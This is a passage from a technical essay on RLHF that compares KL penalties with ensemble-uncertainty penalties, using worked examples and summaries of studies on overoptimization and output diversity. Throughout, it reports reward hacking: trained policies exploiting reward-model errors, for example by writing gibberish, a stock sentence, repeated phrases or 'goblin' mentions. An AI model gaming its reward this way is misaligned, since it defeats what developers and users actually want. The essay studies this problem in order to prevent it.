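Training on the plain mean reward, with a KL penalty measured from $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$, would give the same $\pi^*$. An uncertainty penalty therefore acts like a KL anchor to a different reference policy, one in which answers with uncertain rewards are rarer.

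Whether that new reference is more conventional than the old one depends on how uncertainty relates to rarity. Suppose the variance rises by $c$ for every unit of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so that rarer answers are more uncertain. Then $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $1 + \lambda c/\beta$. With $\lambda = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that power is 2. If the old reference produced one kind of toast 50 times as often as another, the new one would produce it 2,500 times as often as the other. Sampling from the old reference at half the usual temperature would have the same effect. If uncertainty is unrelated to rarity, this sharpening doesn't happen.

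The two penalties also differ in what they do for variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into two parts:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy over whole answers. The other term is higher when the policy gives answers that are likely under the reference. So a KL penalty favours both varied answers and familiar ones. An uncertainty penalty has no entropy term, so if $\beta$ were zero, the best policy would always give whichever answer had the highest $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$.

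### The lead an unusual answer needs

Setting $\pi^*(n) = \pi^*(c)$ for a novel answer $n$ and a conventional answer $c$ gives the lead in mean reward at which they become equally likely:

$$\mu_n - \mu_c = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(n)} + \lambda\,(\sigma_n^2 - \sigma_c^2)$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the version of the formula without the uncertainty term and tests it on a toy problem with two good answers. One has a reward of 0.75. The other has a reward of 1.0 but is about seven times rarer in the reference policy. The formula predicts that the better, rarer answer becomes the more likely one when $\beta$ falls below about 0.13. In the simulation, the preference switched between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

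The KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty are in the same units, so they can be compared directly. For a given pair of answers, the KL penalty is stronger if $\beta$ times the log of the reference ratio exceeds $\lambda$ times the extra variance. Suppose the reference policy writes a conventional toast one time in ten and a novel one time in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$, the novel toast needs a substantial lead of 1.15 points to offset the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value GX-Chen and colleagues call common, it needs a lead of only 0.012 points, and almost any uncertainty penalty would matter more.

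### Four toasts

The effect on a whole policy is harder to guess than the effect on a pair of answers, because all the answers compete for the same probability. Here are invented figures for four toasts to the retiring accountant. The gibberish toast is a looping text that the reward model overrates.

| Toast | Reference probability | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
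| Thanks for years of service | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Joke about spreadsheets | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Balance sheet | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Gibberish | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |

The next table gives the best policy at several settings. Entropy is in nats and is calculated over the four toasts. The last column assumes that the gibberish's true reward is 0 and that the other three mean rewards are correct.

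| Setting | Two stock toasts | Balance sheet | Gibberish | Entropy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| β = 2, λ = 0 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| β = 0.5, λ = 0 | 63% | 12% | 26% | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| β = 0.5, λ = 1 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| β = 0.1, λ = 0 | under 1% | 2% | 98% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| β = 0.1, λ = 0.7 | 75% | 21% | 4% | 1.07 | 1.08 |
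| β = 0.1, λ = 1 | 96% | 4% | under 1% | 0.68 | 1.02 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the uncertainty penalty pushes the model toward conventional outputs, as its critics fear. It cuts the balance-sheet toast from 12% to 5% and lowers entropy. But it also cuts gibberish from 26% to 2%, so the average toast improves.

A developer could instead try to reduce the gibberish with a stronger KL penalty. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 reduces the balance-sheet toast nearly as much, to 6%, and still leaves the gibberish at 8%. The KL penalty doesn't distinguish the two toasts because the reference policy writes them equally often. Since the gibberish has the higher mean reward, it stays more common than the balance-sheet toast at every value of $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ alone never raises the balance-sheet toast above about 14%.

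The balance-sheet toast would need a lead of $2.64\beta + 0.63\lambda$ to become as common as the thank-you toast, and its actual lead is 0.6. At $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the KL penalty contributes 1.32 to the required lead and the uncertainty penalty contributes 0.63, so the KL penalty is the stronger anchor. If $\beta$ falls to 0.1 while $\lambda$ stays at 1, the KL penalty contributes 0.26 and the uncertainty penalty becomes the stronger anchor. The two contributions are equal at $\beta = 0.24$.

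### Why the penalty sometimes helps the novel answer

At $\beta = 0.1$, adding the uncertainty penalty with $\lambda = 1$ raises the balance-sheet toast from 2% to 4% and entropy from 0.10 to 0.68 nats. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same penalty lowers both.

This happens because the probabilities must add up to 1, so each answer's share depends on the others. As $\lambda$ starts to rise from zero, an answer gains probability if its variance is below the average variance of what the policy currently writes, and loses it if its variance is above. At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy mostly writes stock toasts and the average variance is 0.45, so the balance-sheet toast, with a variance of 0.64, loses probability. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy writes almost nothing but gibberish, which raises the average to 1.42, so the balance-sheet toast gains probability.

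That gain doesn't last as $\lambda$ grows. The balance-sheet toast peaks at about 33% near $\lambda = 0.5$, where the gibberish is equally common. At $\lambda = 0.7$ it still makes up 21% of outputs, and the gibberish is down to 4%. Once $\lambda$ passes about 1.13, the balance-sheet toast is rarer than with no penalty. A moderate uncertainty penalty with a weak KL penalty gives the best policy in the table, both for the average toast and for the novel one.

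The penalty's apparent effect on novelty also depends on the baseline. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the balance-sheet toast is twice as common as under the hacked policy but slightly rarer than under the reference policy. An experimenter would therefore report that the penalty helped novelty if they compared the penalized model with an unpenalized one, but a small loss if they compared it with the starting model.

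### Tying the two coefficients together

The choice of $\lambda$ looks arbitrary, and Hahami and colleagues propose to derive it from $\beta$. Alongside the adversarial argument for their cautious score, they give a second line of reasoning that leads to the same form with the signs reversed. Treat an answer with reward $r$ as "good" with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, average that probability over everything the reward might be, and convert the result back to a reward. Both cases fit in one formula:

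$$\tilde r = \pm\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\pm r/\beta}\big] = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} \quad \text{for a Gaussian reward}$$

The minus signs give the pessimistic score, and the plus signs give an optimistic one that raises the score of uncertain answers. The averaging argument is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and by itself it supports optimism. Justifying pessimism requires also assuming that training will push the policy toward the reward model's errors.

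However, using the optimistic score at $\beta = 0.5$ would lower the balance-sheet toast from 12% to 7% and raise the gibberish to 81%, because the gibberish's reward is even more uncertain than the toast's.

For non-Gaussian rewards, further terms appear. The next one depends on skew and has the same sign in both versions. It raises the score when most ensemble members give an answer a middling rating and one rates it very highly. When most rate the answer highly and one rates it very low, the term lowers the score, even in the optimistic version.

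The pessimistic version gives a default penalty of $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.5$ this equals the $\lambda = 1$ used in the table. At $\beta = 2$ the default is 0.25, which lowers the balance-sheet toast only from 6.4% to 6.0% and the gibberish only from 7.9% to 6.7%. Hahami and colleagues therefore say that the plain ensemble mean should suffice under a heavy KL penalty.

At low $\beta$ the default is severe. Under it, the lead that a novel answer needs becomes

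$$\beta L + \frac{\Delta}{2\beta}$$

where $L$ is the log of the reference ratio and $\Delta$ the extra variance. Lowering $\beta$ shrinks the KL part but inflates the uncertainty part. The sum can never be less than $\sqrt{2L\Delta}$, which for the balance-sheet toast against the thank-you toast is 1.82. Its lead is 0.6, so no choice of $\beta$ brings it level. At $\beta = 0.1$ the default $\lambda$ is 5, and the balance-sheet toast's share falls below one in a trillion.

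A developer who follows the default and loosens the KL penalty to get more unusual answers would therefore get fewer. Hahami and colleagues do allow for a separate scaling factor between the two coefficients. They also suggest that hand-tuned values of $\lambda$ may work partly by correcting for variances on the wrong scale, which the default can't do.

### Separate coefficients in one training run

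*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents UP-RLHF, a method that gives the KL penalty and the uncertainty penalty separate coefficients. UP-RLHF estimates uncertainty from the standard deviation across five reward models that share one large network and differ only in small add-on weight matrices, an efficient technique known as LoRA.

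They argue for a second penalty by pointing to a weakness in the usual KL term. If the policy gives a bad response less probability than the reference policy does, the term becomes a bonus for that response. If the reward model also overrates the response, the KL term does nothing to stop the policy from learning it, but an uncertainty penalty would still apply.

UP-RLHF also puts the penalties in different parts of the training loss. The reinforcement learning step subtracts the uncertainty penalty from the reward, measuring uncertainty relative to its average so far. The KL penalty goes into a separate loss, which averages the square of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Zhai and colleagues separate the terms to keep them from interfering with each other, which probably makes training steadier. The best policy still has the form derived above, with the standard deviation in place of the variance,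 because the squared loss on freshly sampled responses has on average the same gradient as a KL penalty with twice the coefficient.

They describe the KL penalty as a constraint from the demonstration data and the uncertainty penalty as a constraint from the preference data. The two can diverge: if a kind of toast is absent from the demonstrations but well represented in the preference data, only the KL penalty discourages it.

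The experiments covered helpful dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries, training against the ensemble's mean reward led to clear overoptimization, and the uncertainty penalty removed it. UP-RLHF reached a higher gold reward than ordinary training, with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. In these runs, the uncertainty penalty acted as an additional anchor even with a KL penalty in place.

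Zhai and colleagues noticed that the penalty also lowered the ordinary reward score. They suggest it may limit exploration of unfamiliar outputs, good or bad, and they list being too conservative about good outputs near the training distribution as a limitation. They didn't measure how many good outputs were lost. Their ensembles' uncertainty did rise as the policy moved away from the starting model, and an uncertainty penalty sharpens the reference policy when uncertainty follows that pattern.

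### Pessimism without a KL penalty

The most direct way to test which anchor holds a policy closer is to remove one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. PET trains caution into the reward model in three steps, rather than computing a variance for each answer.

1. Fit an ordinary reward model to the preference data.
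2. Fine-tune that reward model against an opponent. For each prompt, the opponent samples 64 responses from the starting model and picks the one that the current reward model scores highest. The reward model then learns to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while still predicting the labelled comparisons well.
3. Train the policy on the resulting reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and no KL penalty.

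The second step lowers high scores that the comparisons don't support. If the labels clearly favour a kind of response, its score stays high because lowering it would worsen the fit to those labels. Xu and colleagues prove an offline guarantee that applies to best-of-n policies covered by the data.

They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger language model judged each summary against one written by a person. The starting model won 25.6% of these comparisons.

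| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to severe reward hacking and the pessimistic one didn't. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate by 4.8 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is too pessimistic, because it excludes good policies that are far from the reference policy.

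The figures support the view that the KL penalty is the stronger anchor. It kept both policies within about 12 nats of the reference, while pessimism alone allowed 114. But this measure favours the KL penalty, which limits KL divergence directly. Dropping the penalty improved win rates only slightly. The best pessimistic policy beat the best ordinary one by only 0.6 points against human summaries, and it won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time in direct comparisons with six other methods. A weaker KL penalty might also have restored most of the pessimistic policy's freedom to move away from the reference.

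The 114 nats are more surprising because picking the best of 64 samples can move a policy at most about 3.2 nats from the model that produced them. The reward model thus learned to score cautiously from responses quite close to the starting model, and this caution still worked for a policy much further away.

### What a large KL divergence means

Xu and colleagues don't interpret the 114 nats as a sign that the pessimistic policy had become more original, and their main results include no measure of diversity.

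As noted earlier, KL divergence equals the average of $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's responses, minus the policy's entropy. It is therefore large when the policy's responses are individually improbable under the reference, and larger still when the policy gives few different ones. A policy that always repeats one response can have a large divergence even if that response is typical of the reference, provided it is long. For example, if a policy always repeats a 50-token summary whose tokens each had a probability of about 10% under the reference, the divergence is about 115 nats, although the output is neither diverse nor novel.

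A change that a user would quickly notice can also produce only a small KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy writes a balance-sheet toast once in 1,000 tries and the trained policy writes one once in 20. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats.

Among the four toasts, the policy that writes gibberish 98% of the time has the largest divergence, 2.9 nats, and the lowest entropy. A high KL divergence and a good win rate, as in the PET experiment, rule out gibberish, but they don't distinguish a policy that writes many fresh summaries from one that has settled on a single reliable style.

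### How the KL coefficient affects diversity

If the KL penalty is the stronger anchor, weakening it should make a model less conventional. But most of the evidence on diversity suggests that weakening it makes outputs less diverse.

Researchers have observed since at least 2023 that reinforcement learning makes language models' outputs less diverse. The usual citation is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Kirk and colleagues. GX-Chen and colleagues explain this loss without assuming bad data or failed optimization. Under the optimal policy, the ratio of two answers' probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. If two answers are equally common in the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$ the better one becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely. The objective therefore favors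 a single answer, and a policy that gives only that answer has optimized it correctly.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability. This is true, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will almost never be sampled.

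When two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of the KL coefficient $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the other. This matters for tasks such as mathematics, where a checker gives every correct answer the same reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested a minimal case of this kind. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for printing either 1 or 2, and varied the KL coefficient and the random seed. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up printing only one of the numbers, in most cases 1, which the starting model already preferred. The formula can't fully explain this, because with equal rewards the best policy would keep printing both numbers at the starting model's rates.

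The training process explains the rest. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe a feedback loop. A solution with a small early advantage appears in more of the sampled answers, so training reinforces it more often and it becomes more common still. Rare solutions drop out of the samples and stop receiving any reinforcement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure, which is why the penalty needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the KL penalty no longer has to prevent collapse and only sets how close the policy stays to the reference.

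Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove how training with and without a KL penalty affects a model in a simplified planning problem. The model builds a path between two points in a network step by step and receives a reward of 1 if the path is valid. Without a KL penalty, each update is expected to leave the model's choices among valid next steps no more even than before, and usually less even. This continues after the model has reached perfect accuracy on its training problems. With a KL penalty, any next step that still has a nonzero probability after training has a probability proportional to its probability before training times $e^{p/\beta}$, where $p$ is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path.

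That is the same kind of formula as the joint optimum, and Wang and colleagues call its effect double-edged. If the old model rarely took a valid step, the KL penalty keeps that step from disappearing but also from becoming common. In their experiments with a very small transformer, training without the penalty left one path for each pair of points. Stronger penalties preserved more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy.

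d'Aliberti and colleagues provide the broadest test so far. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with many correct solutions, and a program identifies which solution each answer uses. They measure diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, so a model can't raise its score just by being right more often. With a 3-billion-parameter model, diversity fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons. On Python problems, the model at first solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after one form of training it did so for as few as 22.

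They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with six KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3. On average across the three kinds of problem where they could measure the starting model's diversity, larger coefficients preserved more diversity and produced fewer correct answers, though the details varied a good deal. They also compared the KL penalty with a method that stores one example of each solution found and keeps training on all of them equally.

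| Problem | Method | Diversity | At least one of 8 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients under constraints | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| Choosing ingredients under constraints | Stored solutions | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| Algebra | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| Algebra | Stored solutions | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On the ingredient problems, the starting model already had a diversity of 0.91, so staying close to it worked very well. On algebra, the strong penalty kept a little more diversity but lost most of the correct answers. A KL penalty can preserve whatever variety the reference policy has, but it doesn't encourage the policy to add more.

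These experiments used exact checkers instead of learned reward models, so there was no reward uncertainty to penalize. They show that a model can lose most of its variety with neither penalty applied. A developer who saw a penalized model repeat itself would need to rule out that this would have happened without the penalty before blaming it.

GX-Chen and colleagues report one experiment with a learned reward model, on open-ended chat prompts. The starting model gave 4.01 functionally different answers per prompt. After two standard forms of reinforcement learning, the figures were 3.96 and 3.88, drops well within the margin of error. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell a little more clearly, from 0.22 to 0.19, while variety of wording rose.

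Their own method, MARA, changes the rewards of all answers scoring above a chosen threshold so that they are equally likely at the optimum. This cancels the KL penalty among those answers and leaves it in force for the rest. One version raised the count to 4.62 different answers, and its outputs also scored higher than those of ordinary training on a second reward model not used in training. But MARA relies on every score above the threshold being correct. Applied to the four toasts with a threshold of 1.5, it would make the balance-sheet toast and the gibberish equally common, so it needs separate protection against reward hacking.

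### Training without the KL penalty

Developers of reasoning models increasingly omit the KL penalty. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *PrAg-PO* that three well-known training methods, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, remove it on the grounds that it may limit reasoning by keeping the model too close to the reference policy. PrAg-PO also omits it, and gets variety by mixing many prompt templates during training. These methods were built for problems with checkable answers, where a high score seldom comes from an error in the reward.

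If developers did the same with a learned reward model and an uncertainty penalty, the penalty would be the only anchor left in the objective. For the four toasts, the best policy would depend entirely on $\lambda$. Below 0.5 it would write only gibberish, and above about 0.95 only stock toasts. Between those values it would write the balance-sheet toast for every retiring accountant.

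## The view that penalties protect variety by preventing reward hacking

With a weak KL penalty and no uncertainty penalty, the policy in the four-toast example writes gibberish for almost every retiring accountant, so its toasts are both bad and all alike. If strong optimization usually makes a policy repeat the few patterns its reward model overrates, a penalty that steers it away from those patterns could make its outputs more varied, even if the penalty also prevents some good, unusual toasts.

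The argument assumes that good answers have similar scores and that exploitable errors in the reward raise particular texts far above them. At $\beta = 0.5$, a toast that scores 0.1 above an initially equally common rival becomes only 1.2 times as common, so several good toasts can coexist. A text that scores 3 points above them becomes about 400 times as common as each one. But the reward might instead overrate a stylistic feature, such as a flattering opening. The policy could then add that feature to every toast and keep most of its variety.

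### Choosing the policy to compare with

The fairest comparison for a penalized policy is the best policy that the developer could have trained without the uncertainty penalty. An ideal policy trained on the true value of every toast would beat any penalized policy, but nobody can train one. Comparison with a fully hacked policy makes almost any restraint look good, but a developer who noticed the gibberish would stop training earlier or raise the KL coefficient.

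The quality of that policy depends on what the developer can observe. Researchers with a gold model can stop optimizing when the true score starts to fall. A developer with only a proxy sees a score that keeps rising and may well release a partly hacked model, in which case the hacked policy is a realistic comparison after all.

A cautious developer may also care whether training makes the model worse. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested this by multiplying each response's KL penalty by the variance of its reward. For each of seven pairings of a language model with a reward source, they trained 80 policies with this change and 80 without. The average true reward was statistically the same in both groups, but the change reduced the share of GPT-2 policies that scored below the starting model from 29% to 5%. In the weakest of the seven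 cases, the share fell from 48% to 41%.

Some of that safety may come from a stronger KL penalty overall. In six of the pairings, a language model rated each response with an interval on a scale of 1 to 100. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the loss as written makes the KL penalty on that response 33 times as strong. A policy that barely changes is unlikely to become much worse than the starting model, but it is also unlikely to gain any variety that the starting model lacked.

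### Ensembles against a single reward model

Coste and colleagues ran the founding experiment. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In one condition they mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt. Compared with single reward models, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. When the labels were noisy, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum score or subtracting the variance from the average did not.

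Under PPO, these two cautious rules reduced reward hacking but couldn't stop it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, and the gold score fell significantly.

This is the experiment's best support for the idea that uncertainty penalties protect variety, because a developer who can weaken the KL penalty also weakens the pull toward the reference policy's usual answers. Suppose a novel toast is 1,000 times rarer than a stock toast under the reference policy. To become equally common, it needs a reward 1.38 points higher at $\beta = 0.2$, but only 0.07 points higher at $\beta = 0.01$. If the weaker KL penalty is combined with an uncertainty penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, the novel toast is still better off as long as its extra variance is below about 2.6.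 The actual threshold would depend on the scale of the rewards.

To compare how much caution and averaging each contributed to the improvement, the next table gives win rates against single reward models, judged by gold score, with 25% label noise.

| Method | Proxy size | Mean of five models | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% |
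| Best-of-n | 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-n sampling, most of the advantage comes from averaging. The variance penalty matters more under PPO, where it adds 7 or 8 points. This fits the view if PPO exploits reward errors more than best-of-n sampling does, which seems likely.

Coste and colleagues also extended PPO training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best, so a developer using an ensemble would have less need to guess when to stop training.

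### Training for longer

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that long-term exploration requires reward models that can quantify their uncertainty. Its model, PURM, has two output heads, which give each response a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training maximizes the probability of the human preferences, averaged over the possible rewards of both responses. This tends to reduce $\sigma$ when the model ranks a pair correctly and increase it when the ranking is wrong.

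PURM doesn't penalize $\sigma$ directly. It measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient. For two Gaussian distributions whose means differ by $d$ and whose variances add up to $S$, the coefficient is

$$BC = \sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2/S}\; e^{-d^2/(4S)}$$

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many recent responses, and the penalty is 10 times this uncertainty.

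This penalty works differently from ensemble variance. Suppose every other response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with the same distribution loses 10 points. A response with a mean of 4 loses 1.4 points if its standard deviation is 1 and 5.2 if it is 3. An unusual toast with a high mean can therefore lose fewer points than ordinary toasts even when its score is uncertain, but so can an overrated one. Real scores are more spread out, which would make these differences smaller.

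Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO against several reward models. A language model compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Before training, the policy won 14.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward | Steps to best win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble mean | 896 | 47.0% |
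| Ensemble minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble mean − 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

Comparing the best point of each run is fair to the unpenalized policy, since it assumes that the developer stopped at the right moment. PURM still scores 5.6 points higher. The ensemble results are less encouraging. The ensembles delayed the decline by 256 steps, but the variance rule peaked slightly below the single reward model, so more training before the decline doesn't necessarily produce better answers.

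With a penalty coefficient of 0, PURM performed about as well as an ordinary reward model, and with a coefficient of 50 the policy failed to explore or learn a stable strategy.

### Do hacked policies repeat themselves?

A higher win rate shows that a penalty improved answers, but the claim that it protected variety also requires evidence that reward-hacking policies give similar answers.

In the clearest case, reported in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics using process reward models, which score each step of a solution. With one of these models, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy was producing only a stock sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. A solution's reward was the lowest score among its steps, so adding a step could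 never raise it.

With a second reward model, the same policy instead learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Rewording these solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the gain came from style. The solutions probably shared mannerisms more than a fixed text. In both runs, the problems were also too hard for the policy. Its accuracy never rose above about 4%, so it had little chance to earn reward by solving them correctly.

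Many more studies report repetition inside a single answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against two existing process reward models. Reward rose sharply, accuracy fell, and a score for repeated word sequences came close to its maximum of 1. Coste and colleagues quote an answer about Seattle's airport, from a policy trained on a single reward model, that contains the phrase "major hub" seven times. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports excessive length and incoherent text containing high-reward phrases. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques began repeating the same ones late in training.

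The effect can be modest. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a repetition score of 11.51 for a 4-billion-parameter model before training and 13.58 after training on a hackable reward. With a more robust reward, the score was 7.52. The paper interprets this as preserved diversity, but the score measures repetition within an answer, not similarity between answers. A model could give nearly the same answer every time without repeating a phrase within it, or repeat itself in a different way in each answer.

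Phrases that recur across answers are more relevant evidence for this view. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "love" reactions from users. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of its responses at baseline, 2.0% after moderate optimization and 2.8% after aggressive optimization. The trend is clear, but more than 97% of responses still didn't contain the word.

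OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a similar habit in ChatGPT, whose use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. This reward favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality prompt as in samples with it.

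Reward hacking can reduce diversity while increasing novelty. The goblins were unusual at first, but they made answers more alike as they spread. The novelty may not last. OpenAI later found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. If a model trained on such data becomes the reference policy, goblins are no longer unusual under that policy, and a KL penalty helps preserve them. An uncertainty penalty might not have prevented the habit, because reward models that all overrate goblins would not disagree about them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses this problem of shared errors.

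Falling entropy is weaker evidence of reward hacking. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) treats entropy collapse as a general problem in reinforcement learning for reasoning, and variety also fell in the exact-checker experiments described earlier, which had no reward model to hack. *Long-MDR* (2026) points out that entropy should fall as a policy becomes confident in useful behaviour. Its training system flags collapse only when entropy keeps falling while reward is no longer improving. That test can't identify hacking either, because a hacked policy's proxy reward may still be rising.

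Most training runs wouldn't record a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that scores for individual outputs can't show that a policy keeps producing the same good output. The lack of reports of hacked policies converging on similar answers is therefore weak evidence against the view. It seems well established that hacked text is often repetitive. Hacked policies plausibly also give similar answers to the same prompt, but there is little direct evidence of this, and the most dramatic example involves a small policy on problems it couldn't solve.

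### Safe from hacking, but still typical

If an uncertainty penalty prevents collapse onto gibberish, a policy writing tributes to an accountant might alternate between thanking them for years of service and joking about spreadsheets. Its output would be more varied than the hacked policy's but still entirely conventional, so the view that penalties protect variety and the concern that they lead to conventional output can both be right.

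In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when PPO maximized the mean score, but rose by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalized policy therefore kept to responses on which the reward models agreed almost as much as they had at the start. This would happen whether the policy was avoiding exploitable errors or good but unfamiliar answers.

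Their printed examples are also mixed. When a prompt asked for an analogy for cloud computing, best-of-n sampling with the variance penalty chose an answer that used a stack of pancakes. The PPO policy trained with the same kind of penalty compared the cloud to a library and repeated the words "access the data quickly and easily" four times. Two answers can't establish a tendency, but the penalty evidently doesn't rule out odd images, and it doesn't always prevent repetition.

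Developers can also prevent reward hacking without penalizing uncertainty. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update part of the reward model during training. This raised the win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over ordinary training. The updates use no new human labels and instead treat the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring responses as winner and loser, so they can't teach it that people like an unusual kind of response. But the method doesn't subtract reward for unfamiliarity. If this method or a better reward model prevents hacking as well as uncertainty penalties do, protecting variety is a reason to prevent hacking, but not specifically a reason to penalize uncertainty.

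Defenders of the penalty can reply that it lets developers safely optimize for longer, which gives good but rare answers more chances to appear. Suppose the policy writes the balance-sheet toast once in 1,000 tries, and an ordinary reward model starts choosing worse answers beyond 16 samples. A developer who stops at 16 has a 1.6% chance of seeing the toast. If an uncertainty penalty makes 12,500 samples safe, the toast is almost certain to appear.

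But if the toast's lead in mean reward is smaller than its extra uncertainty penalty, a stock toast will beat it however many samples the system draws. The reply therefore holds for rare answers whose scores are fairly certain or whose leads are large. PURM's higher peak is consistent with the policy finding such answers, but its win rates don't show whether the improvement came from unusual answers or from better versions of the usual ones.

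### Weak and strong optimization

Optimization is weak when the KL penalty is heavy, training is short or the system draws few samples. The policy then rarely finds the texts that its reward model overrates, so there is little hacking to prevent. If the protective view is right, an uncertainty penalty should add little or no variety under these conditions, and it could cause a small loss of good unusual answers. Coste and colleagues' gold scores fit the first part of this prediction, since the cautious rules had their clearest advantage at small KL coefficients.

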